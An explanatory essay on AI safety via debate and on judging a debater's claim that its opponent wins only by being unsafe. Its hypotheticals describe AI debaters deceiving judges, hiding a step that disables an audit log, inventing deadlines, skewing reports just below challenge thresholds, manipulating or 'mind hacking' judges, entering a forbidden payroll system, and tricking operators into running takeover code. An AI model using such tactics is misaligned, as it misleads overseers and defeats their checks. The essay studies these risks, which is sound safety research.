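# Debates about the debate: judging whether an AI debater wins only because it is unsafe

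## How AI debate works and what the judge decides

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot reliably check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, among others, have worked on it since.

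A debater that is losing the argument about the question can claim that its opponent is winning only because the opponent is unsafe. It can say that the winning answer hides some harm, that the arguments manipulate the judge, or that the system making them has bad aims. The literature has no settled name for this claim, which is called a "safety accusation" here. A judge cannot simply ignore a safety accusation, since it might be true, and the rules of the debate offer no obvious way to settle it.

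### The problem debate addresses

Training a model to behave well requires a person or a system that can tell good behaviour from bad. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard that judgement is. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. There are other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, that a person cannot perform but can recognise. In the hardest tasks, a person can do neither, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer contains a flaw too subtle to notice. The examples in the announcement that went with the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), are an agent working in computer security and one coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

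Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. In 2018 this was mostly a worry about the future, but it is less so now. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats the full output of an autonomous AI agent as very hard for even an expert to judge directly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Nobody can grade that much text by hand at the pace training needs.

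In debate, a second AI system, as capable as the first, looks for flaws in the first system's answer. Criticism alone is not enough, because it may be bogus and the person may be no better able to judge it than to judge the answer. So the first system replies, the critic responds, and they continue until the dispute has narrowed to something the person can judge. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. If AlphaZero, a Go program far stronger than any human, proposes a move, a novice can't tell whether it is good. But the novice can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best countermove, then ask for an answer to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score.

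AI researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem in turn and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates these methods from judged debate. The safety accusation has to be made to a judge, and these methods don't have one.

### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the game of Irving and colleagues runs as follows.

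1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The reward is zero-sum, which means that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss. Each debater therefore tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. The method doesn't require anyone to defend a false answer, although many experiments assign sides to see how a liar fares. After training, the user asks a question and the system answers without a debate.

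Debate pits the systems against each other instead of rewarding both for being honest, because the judge depends on each debater having a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both for honesty and thought it made things worse. No one has a definition of honesty that a training process could reward, so two debaters with a shared reward could settle on statements that sound consistent but are false.

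In the running example, two debaters, conventionally named Alice and Bob, argue about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, so Alaska now looks right. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because it sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is a poor signal for stopping, since a judge could have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third.

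A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would also cover the beaches, the summer temperatures, the time of year and alternatives such as Hawaii. It would form a tree in which every point branches into all the possible replies to it, and no person could read the whole tree. A debate follows one path through it. The judge has reason to trust that path because opponents chose it. Bob wants to win, so he raises his strongest objection to Alaska, and if that fails, the weaker ones he passed over would presumably have failed too. For the same reason, a debater who changes arguments midway should lose. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

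An example from the same paper shows how much checking this can save. Alice states how many primes lie below some very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one of the halves must also be false, and Bob says which. She divides that half in two and he picks again, until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests. For a range of a billion, this takes about thirty halvings. The judge checks only some simple sums and one number, but Alice cannot lie about the total without getting caught, provided that Bob knows which half is wrong at each step.

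### Why honesty is supposed to win

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat the claim as empirical, and it could be true for some judges and questions and false for others.

If the claim holds, they hope that honest play will be the equilibrium of the game. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. If Alice lies and Bob can refute her, she loses and would do better to tell the truth, so lying is not an equilibrium. If both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, each looking for details the other has missed, neither gains by switching.

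Training is supposed to find this equilibrium through self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself. Because the opponent improves along with the model, the debates get harder while the sides stay evenly matched. The method needs an even match because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play converges. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a copy that has gone back to lying. They were also unsure how debaters behave when they are close to the equilibrium but have not reached it, as would be the case in any real system.

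The paper supports debate mathematically with an analogy to complexity theory. It assumes that the judge is an error-free algorithm that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows manageably with the size of the question) and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Under these assumptions, optimal debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, while the same judge checking answers directly can handle only questions in NP. This shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can establish in principle, but not that fallible people judge well enough or that any trainable system would play optimally.

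Recent evidence on the central claim is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between two AI models. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It did not rise in consultancy, the comparison condition in which a single AI argues to the judge with no opponent. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain from debate in most settings.

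Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the claim from the other direction by taking AI debates about detective stories and rewriting one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example with needless jargon, padding or logical fallacies. The verdicts of 369 participants moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, regardless of whether that side was accusing the real culprit. The study used only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure measures the effect of tricks selected because they seemed likely to work, which is also how a debater in training would select its tricks.

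### What the verdict says

Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Later work has changed the wording for particular purposes, but the judge always names one of the two debaters.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both sides of a debate about competition-style mathematics. Their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, is the one behind the post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means learning to exploit a judge's errors instead of doing the task. Alice solves a problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker Gemini model judges. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of votes she receives, and Bob's is 1 − *r*, so if Alice gets six votes, she receives 0.75 and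 Bob receives 0.25. (The rewards add up to one rather than zero, which makes no difference to the equilibria.) The judge is instructed to decide solely on whether Alice's original answer is correct and to ignore persuasive language. The instructions include nothing about whether either player is safe, which isn't relevant to judging a mathematics problem.

The verdict also affects the debaters' behavior more than their instructions do. In one version, the designers told Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm Alice's solution when he found no real flaw in it. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned him nothing. Kenton and colleagues found that he behaved the same way as a Bob instructed to attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. They keep only Alice's first answer when the system goes into use, and they consider the protocol to be working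 correctly even if Bob lies, as long as he makes that answer better.

A win means that a particular judge, under a particular instruction, preferred one side to the other. The judge has no way to record that Bob is right but dangerous, or that neither system deserves any trust. Claiming that debate training has made a system safe takes much more. According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer would have to argue that training had come close to the game's equilibrium, that a system at that equilibrium makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases, that the fraction stays small once the system is in use, and that mistakes at that rate cannot do unacceptable harm. They do not think anyone can make this argument convincingly yet. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adds that the debate itself can be unsafe even when the verdict is correct. Usually many sets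 of true statements would win, and a debater can choose among them to influence what the judge believes about something else.

Irving and colleagues relied on the opponent to deal with an unsafe debater. If Alice tries to manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous, they write, Bob can win by pointing out the attempt. Such an accusation is therefore a legitimate move that can win the debate, but a false one can also win if the judge believes it. They also note that when only winning counts, a player who is behind has reason to gamble, as a losing Go player might by starting a large fight on the board. A debater with no arguments left about the question has nothing to lose by gambling on an accusation.

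In a hypothetical case, a town asks which of two control programs to install at its water plant. Alice argues for the first and Bob for the second. Bob says that the first program stops the pumps whenever a sensor fails. Alice replies that there is a backup sensor. Bob answers that the backup runs off the same circuit, the judge confirms this on the wiring diagram, and Alice has no reply. In her last statement, she says, "Bob is winning only because he is unsafe. His program lets an outside system take over the pumps, and he has kept you looking at one sensor so that you would not ask about that. A system that argues this way does not want what the town wants."

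Bob was right about the sensor, and Alice has not disputed it. The judge cannot tell from the wiring diagram whether Alice is right about Bob, but must still name one winner.

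## What it means to win only because of being unsafe

In her last statement in the water plant debate, Alice complained about Bob's program, his arguments and his aims. Any of these complaints could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

In an invented example, a company has to move its payroll from an old database to a new one, and two debaters propose plans to the operations manager, who is the judge. Alice would move one department at a time over six months, for $900,000. Bob would move everything in one weekend, for $500,000. The company can do without the old database for 48 hours, and Bob's copying takes 40. Bob's plan looks better. But step 112 of 300 switches off the audit log, which records who has read or changed each entry, so that the copying runs faster. No later step switches the log back on. Once the new system is running, anyone with access could redirect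 an employee's salary to another bank account without leaving a record.

### Unsafe answers, unsafe arguments and unsafe agents

Alice can attack the plan itself by pointing to step 112. She is then accusing Bob of giving an unsafe answer, which is a claim about consequences, and they can argue about it just as they argue about the price. Bob might reply that the new database keeps its own log, and Alice might point to the setting that disables that log too, which the manager can check in the plan. Like the passport objection in the vacation debate, hers is an object-level claim, meaning a claim about the question in front of the judge, as long as that question is which plan the company should adopt. If the manager had asked only which plan was cheaper, the missing log would be irrelevant.

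Alice can also attack the way Bob argued. Suppose Bob told the manager that the vendor of the old database will end support on 1 March, which would rule out a six-month plan, but he made the date up. Alice's complaint is then about an unsafe argument. This is a meta-level claim because it concerns Bob's conduct in the debate, not the payroll. An invented date is an easy case because the manager can phone the vendor. It is much harder if everything Bob said was true and Alice complains that he talked about the price for four speeches so that nobody would read step 112. Debaters are entitled to stress their best points, so Alice would need to explain where emphasis becomes manipulation.

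Finally, Alice can say that Bob wants the log off so that he can alter the payroll later without anyone noticing. This accuses Bob of being an unsafe agent, and it is a claim about his aims. A Bob with those aims could have written step 112, but so could a Bob who copied a common trick for speeding up databases and forgot what it would do, or a Bob who had learned in training that judges look at prices and dates and rarely ask about logs. All three would submit the same plan and might give the same speeches. In self-play, Alice and Bob are also copies of one model, so if Bob has bad aims, Alice probably has them too, and her accusation counts against both of them.

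Alignment researchers make a similar distinction between answers and agents. Outer alignment concerns whether training rewards the right behaviour, and inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues what the training rewarded. Buhl and colleagues rely on debate for outer alignment. For inner alignment they rely on continuing to train the system while it is in use, and only in settings that can tolerate some errors. So even in this optimistic sketch, winning debates does not by itself show what the winner is aiming at.

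### What the word "only" adds

When Alice accuses Bob of winning only because his plan is unsafe, she is making the counterfactual claim that he would have lost without the unsafe feature. Proving that the plan is unsafe is not enough to prove this.

Suppose Bob's plan left the audit log on. If the copying then took 44 hours, it would still fit into the weekend, and Bob would win with a safe version of the plan that was almost as good. His original plan would be unsafe, but that would not be why it was winning. If the copying took 70 hours, it would not fit into the weekend. Everything that made his original plan attractive would then depend on step 112, and Alice would be right that Bob was winning only because his plan was unsafe.

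The imagined debate used for comparison depends on what is said to be unsafe. If it is the answer, the comparison is with Bob's plan without the harmful step, or with his next-best plan if the first doesn't work without it. If it is the argument, the plan stays the same and Bob argues for it without the invented deadline. The comparison is harder if it is the agent. Bob would have to be replaced by an equally able debater with good aims, who might have proposed a different plan and defended it differently, leaving little of the real debate to compare. People could agree on everything that happened in the debate and still disagree about whether Bob won because of his aims.

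The counterfactual test also goes wrong if one applies it to each unsafe feature separately. Suppose Bob invents both the deadline and a story about a competitor whose gradual migration failed, and either lie alone would have persuaded the manager. Bob would still win without any one of the lies, so the test misses that he is winning by lying. A sensible version of the test removes all the unsafe features together.

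Even then, the test only compares Bob with Alice. Alice's plan could have a dangerous step of its own that neither debater mentioned, even if Bob would have lost without step 112.

### An unsafe debater can still be right

Even if Bob does mean to tamper with the payroll, Alice's plan still costs $900,000. If he says so, he is right, whatever his reasons. A system with bad aims may even have a good reason to be right nearly all the time, since people who find it reliable will keep adopting its plans.

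The same holds for manipulative arguments. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, a participant who noticed the tricks in a speech would have had a reason to discount it, but would not have learned who committed the crime.

A debater's aims do matter for anything the judge has to take on trust. If Bob reports that a trial copy took 40 hours and the manager can't repeat the trial, her opinion of Bob should affect how much she believes the figure, but not if she timed the copy herself. Proof that Bob is unsafe therefore weakens only what depended on his word. It doesn't show that the opposite of what he said is true.

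The manager could still reasonably refuse to run a 300-step plan written by a system she believes is malicious, even if every step she has checked is fine. Whether to use Bob's work is a separate question from which plan is better, but a verdict that names one winner has to settle both.

Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a win in a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the other debater played reasonably and raised all the relevant criticisms. If Alice never opened step 112, Bob's win is weak evidence for his plan, whatever his aims were.

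### How being unsafe could help a debater win

An unsafe debater's most obvious advantage is a wider choice of tactics. A safe debater won't invent deadlines, threaten the manager or flatter her into skipping the appendix. BlueDot's introductory article *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* lists as a possible problem that the true answer isn't always the most persuasive one, so training might teach unscrupulous strategies. One such tactic is the obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate, as BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update* explains. But having more tactics doesn't always help, since every false statement gives Alice something to expose. Inventing a deadline helps Bob only if he gains more from the judges who miss the lie than he loses with the judges who catch it.

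A debater can also gain by proposing answers with hidden drawbacks. The manager compares prices and dates. Bob's plan saves money partly by creating a risk of fraud, which neither the price nor the date reflects. Alice's plan looks worse because some of its $900,000 pays for keeping the log running on both systems, an expense that Bob left out.

Irving and colleagues thought that an opponent could expose such safety problems even in answers too long for the judge to read, such as a 100-page report. Each debater would reveal only selected parts of the answers. If Bob had written something harmful, Alice could warn the judge about it while most of the text stayed hidden. Irving and colleagues add that this depends on their safety claims being true. On this view, the missing log helps Bob only if Alice can't find it among the 300 steps, or finds it but can't make the manager see why it matters.

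The remaining advantage is ability that the safe debater has given up. Say the company lets the debaters read the documentation but keeps them out of the live payroll system. Alice obeys, but Bob gets in anyway and measures how fast the data copies, so his estimate of 40 hours is better than any Alice can offer. Being unsafe has improved Bob's answer as well as its appearance, and a manager who prefers his estimate is judging it correctly. The gap between the two estimates is an example of what people in the field call the "safety tax", the performance a developer loses by making a system safe.

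Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would not impose such a tax. If lies are harder to tell than to refute, they hoped, debaters at equilibrium would be approximately as strong as "unrestricted AI", meaning agents trained with no safety measures. They reasoned that debate changes what a model is rewarded for but doesn't limit how the model is built. They compared this with AlphaZero, whose training explores a tree of possible moves but whose neural networks are of a general kind unrelated to that tree. This lack of restriction mattered to them because they wanted safe methods to be competitive with unsafe alternatives. If their hope is right, Alice can do whatever Bob can do except that she isn't willing to lie, and lying should lose Bob more debates than it wins.

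The original theory, however, demanded a lot of the honest debater. It assumed that she could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out. In the prime-counting example, a liar can make up any two figures that add up to her false total, but her opponent needs to know the true counts. On real computers, lying could take far less computation than honesty. The newer paper constructs protocols in which an honest debater can succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that may use exponentially many. In theory, this removes the honest debater's computational disadvantage, but it can't help Alice if she loses because she respected the company's access rules.

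### Does a safe debater have to be competitive?

In July 2020, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen argued over this question in the comments on his forum post *The “AI Debate” Debate*, mainly with Paul Christiano, one of the three people who had proposed debate. "Competitive" here means roughly as capable as a system built without regard to safety.

Cohen's main worry was a takeover rather than judges choosing wrong answers. He thought each debater would have a reason to trick the human operator into running code that takes over the world, replaces the operator and declares that debater the winner. Having an opponent in the debate didn't reassure him much, because both debaters would be pushing the operator in dangerous directions. He put more weight on a debater's horizon, his term for the number of future operator inputs it tries to influence. He was fairly sure that an agent with a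 horizon of one would never construct an existentially dangerous argument. He didn't rule out a takeover at a horizon of a thousand, and he thought one very likely at a million.

Cohen suggested starting with a short horizon and lengthening it until the system just becomes useful. His own proposal was to put the human moderator in a sealed room and end the debate when the moderator leaves. A debater would then gain nothing by having code run outside the room, because the result would already be decided. If debate could avoid existential danger in one of these ways, Cohen saw no need to settle beforehand whether people can judge arguments far above their level. Researchers could try debate and adjust the rules until it worked, or give up.

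Christiano gave two reasons to worry beforehand about whether debate would work. The first was that research at this stage aims to find out which approaches are plausible, so whether a method would work matters as much as whether it is safe. Cohen accepted that. The second was that a scheme like debate is unlikely to be "safe without being approximately competitive". Christiano described the purpose of debate as getting honest answers that can compete with those of a potential malicious agent, and then using the honest answers to stop that agent from causing trouble. If the honest answers can't compete, people are back to supervising a much smarter AI directly.

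Cohen thought this conflated two ideas. He considered "safe" a good term for "this AI isn't trying to kill me", and thought an AI that can also protect people from other AIs should have a different name. He agreed that a debate system that gave no useful answers wouldn't help anyone stop a malicious AI. But it wouldn't be dangerous either, and people could find out it was useless by trying it.

Christiano replied that the two properties are not so easy to separate in debate, which uses aligned agents to guide the training of another agent. If the guides are not competitive, they will miss some of what the trained agent does, and it can learn to do whatever they miss. He argued that, in the limit, training would then converge on an agent that kills you. So he knew of no process resembling debate that could produce an agent harmless in Cohen's sense unless it was also competitive.

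Cohen was not persuaded that a strong opponent would make a debate safe. He thought it critically dangerous to run one between two systems that would each kill him if they could get away with it. He compared them to two equally good basketball players shooting at one hoop from opposite sides, each trying to score first. Their shots may collide for a while, but he expected one to go in eventually if the shot isn't too difficult.

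They also disagreed about how much time a careful developer would have. Christiano doubted that his point about safety and competitiveness would matter much in practice, because if your own AI could easily kill you to win a debate, somebody else's AI would probably have killed you already to take your money. Safety without competitiveness matters mostly to a developer with a very large lead. Cohen thought such a lead was likely and would last at least a few months, perhaps over a year. Christiano disagreed and expected many people to have valuable AI systems well before anyone had a very dangerous one. Cohen became less confident and proposed that researchers make separate plans for the two situations. Christiano had long been concerned about competitiveness, and AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that he cares more about it than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,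 an older AI safety organisation, does.

Cohen was asked for other ways to prevent a system from deceiving its overseers, and he suggested an AI that shows people messages to help them make predictions. The overseers would score those predictions against what would have happened if nobody had seen the message, so the AI couldn't earn a better score by using the message to change the world. Christiano objected that if the AI were simply limited, it would be unclear how to keep the arrangement stable. Cohen's own short-horizon agent shows how much less useful a limit can make an AI. A third participant argued that even this agent could be dangerous if it were allowed to print long messages. Cohen explained that he had pictured it printing one word at a time, and agreed that it would be useless at a horizon of one.

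A safety accusation depends on Cohen's use of "safe." When Alice says that Bob beat her only because he is unsafe, she assumes that a debater can be safe and lose. On Cohen's view, losing does not make her less safe. The company could adopt her slower plan, and a developer with a long lead could use her instead of Bob and accept weaker answers. But because the verdict went to Bob, the developer would have to learn from some other source that she was the safe one.

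Christiano thinks the situation is worse if the accusation is true. The judge relies on Alice's criticisms to catch Bob, and if Bob can beat her by being unsafe, the judge has lost that protection. Awarding her this debate would not restore it, because Bob could win the next one the same way unless she becomes strong enough to beat him.

On training by debate, Christiano has the stronger argument. Cohen's sealed room removes one motive for harm, seizing control of the result. It does nothing about step 112, because Bob doesn't need any code to run during the debate. He wins by proposing a plan that looks cheap, and the harm comes when the company carries it out.

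### What training learns from an unsafe win

Rewarding wins teaches a model to give correct answers only if correct answers are the ones that win. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues therefore makes separate claims about a model's skill at the debate game and its honesty. A model that wins by hiding drawbacks could satisfy the claim about skill and still be dishonest.

A hypothetical example shows how an unsafe tactic can spread through training even if its advantage is small. At first, one debater in ten uses the tactic. Those who use it beat those who don't 60% of the time, and all other pairings are even. If each round of training copies debaters in proportion to how often they win, more than half of them use the tactic after twelve rounds, and about 90% after twenty-two. Real training adjusts a single model instead of copying individuals, but it also makes the model more likely to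 repeat whatever it did in the debates it won. The tactic can therefore spread without anyone intending it. The spread is also hard to see from the scores, because in self-play the opponent learns the tactic too, so the model still wins half of its debates against itself.

If opponents instead expose the tactic often enough that its users win only 40% of the time against ordinary debaters, training gradually removes it. So rewarding wins selects for unsafe behaviour only when that behaviour wins more often than it loses, and the central claim of Irving and colleagues is that lying does not. Training the judge can also help. In the setup described in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, human judges find out whether they answered each question correctly, so they can learn which tactics fooled them. Judges can only get this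 feedback on questions with known answers, which aren't the kind debate is meant for.

Aims are harder to deal with because the reward depends only on how the judge responds to what the debaters say. Two models that make the same statements get the same reward, even if one wants to help the company and the other wants access to its payroll. Training therefore does not discourage bad aims that lead to good debating, and it favours them if they help a model find winning moves that a well-meaning one would not look for. A developer also cannot count on correcting these aims later. Irving and colleagues treat alignment as a training problem because an unaligned agent's behaviour and incentives are difficult to fix after training.

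If the manager chooses Bob's plan, Bob gets one reward for everything he did in the debate: his accurate estimate of the copying time, the deadline he made up, and step 112. Training therefore makes all three more likely next time.

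## Why the transcript cannot settle the accusation

Training would stop reinforcing Bob's lies if the payroll manager ruled for Alice whenever her accusation was true and for Bob whenever it was false. The manager can sometimes do this, as when Alice points to step 112 and the manager can read it. But when Alice says only that Bob is winning because he is unsafe, the manager has to rely on what the two debaters have told her, and both are trained to win.

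### Accusing costs nothing

Suppose Alice expects to lose 19 times out of 20 if she keeps arguing about the payroll. If one manager in five would believe an unsupported accusation, she does better by making one. This is true whether or not Bob is unsafe, because losing after a false accusation earns her the same reward as losing without one.

An invented example shows what this does to the accusation's value as evidence. Take 1,000 debates in which one side is losing, and suppose that the winning side is unsafe in 100 of them. Before anyone makes an accusation, the judge should put the chance that the winning side is unsafe at 10%. Losing debaters accuse their opponents 90% of the time, whether or not the accusation is true, so judges hear 90 true accusations and 810 false ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accused debater is unsafe is

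(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.1,

which is where the judge started.

Evidence supports the accusation only if it turns up more often when the accusation is true. Suppose a certain kind of contradiction appears in the speeches of 60% of unsafe debaters and 5% of safe ones, which is 60 of the 100 unsafe debaters and 45 of the 900 safe ones. A judge who finds the contradiction should put the chance that the debater is unsafe at 60 in 105, or about 57%. If she looks and doesn't find it, the chance falls to about 4.5%. She may have known where to look because of the accusation, but it doesn't otherwise affect either figure.

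Even at 57%, she would be wrong about nearly half of the debaters she judged unsafe. The figure also assumes that a losing debater can't create the evidence. If losing debaters learned to trap safe opponents into apparent contradictions in 40% of debates, she would see the same evidence against 60 unsafe debaters and 360 safe ones, and the chance that any one of them was unsafe would drop to 14%. Training encourages these traps because it rewards a debater for producing whatever the judge treats as a sign of danger.

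The same thing happens to accusations. If losing debaters accused only 30% of their safe opponents, an accusation would raise the judge's probability that the opponent is unsafe from 10% to 25%. But once judges acted on accusations, false ones would win more debates, so training would produce more of them, and judges would have less reason to believe any accusation.

To discourage gambling in general, Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge give Alice a score between −1 and 1, and Bob the opposite score, instead of naming a winner. A gamble that makes a lucky win more likely but lowers Alice's average score would then be a bad move. This would deter a false accusation if the judge marked Alice down heavily for it, but only if she knew it was false.

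An accusation about a debater's aims is especially hard to support from a transcript. Holland and colleagues imagine a debater that must prove a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove its case honestly while choosing evidence that hints at poor maintenance. In their mathematical model of this, one debater reports a probability at every step and the other can challenge any report that looks wrong. If the first debater skews every report slightly in the same direction, no single report is far enough off to be challenged successfully. The debater wins about as often as an honest one, and the hints add up over the steps.

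Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over many rounds. The smallest steady bias this can catch shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so checking 100 rounds together can expose a bias about a tenth as large as checking one round can. The judge has to do more work, and she learns only that the reports lean one way, which could also happen if the debater had no hidden purpose and was bad at estimating.

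### Both debaters are the same model

Self-play keeps Alice and Bob evenly matched, so it is fair to ask Alice to find the faults in Bob's plan. But they are copies of one model, so if Bob is inclined to tamper with the payroll, Alice almost certainly is too.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has bad aims, and Alice then produces evidence that raises the manager's suspicion of Bob to 90%. Her suspicion of Alice must also rise to 90%. She has learned that the company probably shouldn't use either of them, but she has no reason to prefer one to the other. Zero-sum rewards also prevent her from acting on what she has learned, because she can't penalise Bob without rewarding Alice. Ruling for Alice rewards the model for making accusations, and ruling for Bob rewards it for whatever he did to look safe, but neither ruling gives the model better aims.

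The accusation also undermines Alice as a witness. If it is true, the manager is hearing it from a system with bad aims that finds it useful to make the accusation. Such a system may still tell the truth in order to win, but the manager can't accept the accusation on Alice's word, because accepting it would give her reason to distrust Alice.

This argument applies to aims, but it has much less force against complaints about what one debater did in one debate. Bob, not Alice, wrote step 112 and invented the vendor's deadline. Two copies of a model read different instructions and earlier speeches, and chance affects which words each produces, so one can lie in a debate where the other doesn't.

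A debater's role can also affect whether it argues honestly. In the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues, only the critic had a reason to attack sound solutions. A model could therefore argue dishonestly as the critic and honestly as the solver. A judge who punished the critic would be punishing real misconduct, even though the solver would have done the same in the critic's place.

Irving and colleagues suggest playing each debate twice with the sides exchanged, to cancel any advantage from speaking first. This could also help a judge assess an accusation of misconduct. If the misconduct moves to the other copy when the roles change, it comes from the role rather than from one particular copy.

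They also consider treating every statement as the work of a separate agent with its own reward. The Alice who speaks seventh would then have no reason to defend a lie told by the Alice who spoke second, and could expose it. But the judge would have to grade each statement separately, which is harder than picking a winner, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes.

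Using different models weakens the symmetry more directly. If Alice and Bob come from separate developers, evidence about Bob's aims can raise the manager's suspicion of Bob without changing her 10% suspicion of Alice. But models from separate developers may still share faults if they were trained on similar data by similar methods. Different models are also less likely to be evenly matched, so there is again a danger that the stronger one will tell lies the weaker one can't refute.

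### A manipulated judge rules on the manipulation

When Alice says that Bob is manipulating the manager, the person who has to decide whether she is right is the manager.

Irving and colleagues discuss an extreme version of this problem, the "mind hack", in which a sufficiently capable system talks a person into doing something dangerous. They think it unlikely that a single short sentence could do this, so they propose keeping statements short enough that a hack would take many of them. The opponent speaks between these statements and can win by pointing out the attempt.

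This works only if the judge can still consider the warning fairly. In an invented case, Bob says in his first speech, "Alice is going to tell you that I am hiding something. Losing debaters nearly always do." He is right about losing debaters. When Alice does warn the manager, she fulfills Bob's prediction and makes him look more reliable. The manager can't settle the matter by examining her own reactions either, because a good argument and a good trick can leave her feeling equally convinced.

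A debater can also use a safety warning to manipulate the judge. Suppose Alice says that Bob has hidden a program in the payroll database and that the manager must run a certain script at once to remove it. A manager who takes safety seriously may be more likely to run the script than one who doesn't. In *The “AI Debate” Debate*, Cohen suspected that some topics would make it much easier than others for a debater to trick its operator into running code. He singled out debates about how to stop bad actors from deploying dangerous AI as possibly very risky. A safety accusation can make a debate about payroll resemble one of those.

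Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters at equilibrium would not try to hack the judge at all. But they described an "uneasy dichotomy" between two reasons why a developer might be safe. The debaters might stay honest throughout training, or the debate might work well enough to correct a debater that suddenly turned dishonest. If the developer is safe only because the debaters have stayed honest, the system probably could not cope with a large change in their behaviour. A long record without a successful manipulation would look the same in either case.

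Long periods of honesty could even weaken the second protection. In the training cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, honest debaters forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. An Alice who hasn't faced a manipulative Bob for a million debates has had no practice at making a true accusation convincing, and her judge has had no practice at recognising one. A developer could keep older versions of the model as opponents, as the first version of the Go program AlphaGo did, although later versions of AlphaGo managed without them. Irving and colleagues say this isn't guaranteed to prevent the cycle. Old opponents would also mostly give Alice practice against old tricks.

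A developer might detect a manipulative debater from its results. Irving and colleagues suggest that a model learning to hack the judge could start to win every debate in which it speaks first. That pattern shows up only across many debates, so the manager couldn't see it in the one she is judging. The pattern would also appear too late if the first successful hack freed the system from its developer's control, a case known as a treacherous turn.

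### Knowing that something is wrong but not where

Alice can know that she is right about Bob and still have no evidence to show the manager. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a version of this problem when they tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and they described it in a 2020 forum post, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater could often build an argument whose conclusion both sides knew was false, but in which neither side could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

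Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, but when they wrote, nobody had found the two primes. The debaters argue about whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself.

1. The honest debater says that it does. A standard test shows that the number isn't prime, and the debater proves the test reliable in two steps: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never goes wrong when it identifies such a number.
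2. The dishonest debater says that it doesn't. It picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and no prime factor above X. It chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are about equally likely to be true.
3. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. A debater that could always say which would be able to find the factors.
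4. The dishonest debater gives the same answer about the honest proof. One of its two steps must be wrong, it says, but it doesn't know which.

In the prime-counting example of Irving and colleagues, Bob defeated Alice by saying at every stage which half of the range contained her error. Here the honest debater can't locate the error this way. If the two sides keep breaking their claims into smaller ones, they end with a claim that one debater calls true and the other calls very probably true. Such claims are always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one, so a judge who checks only a few will usually see no difference.

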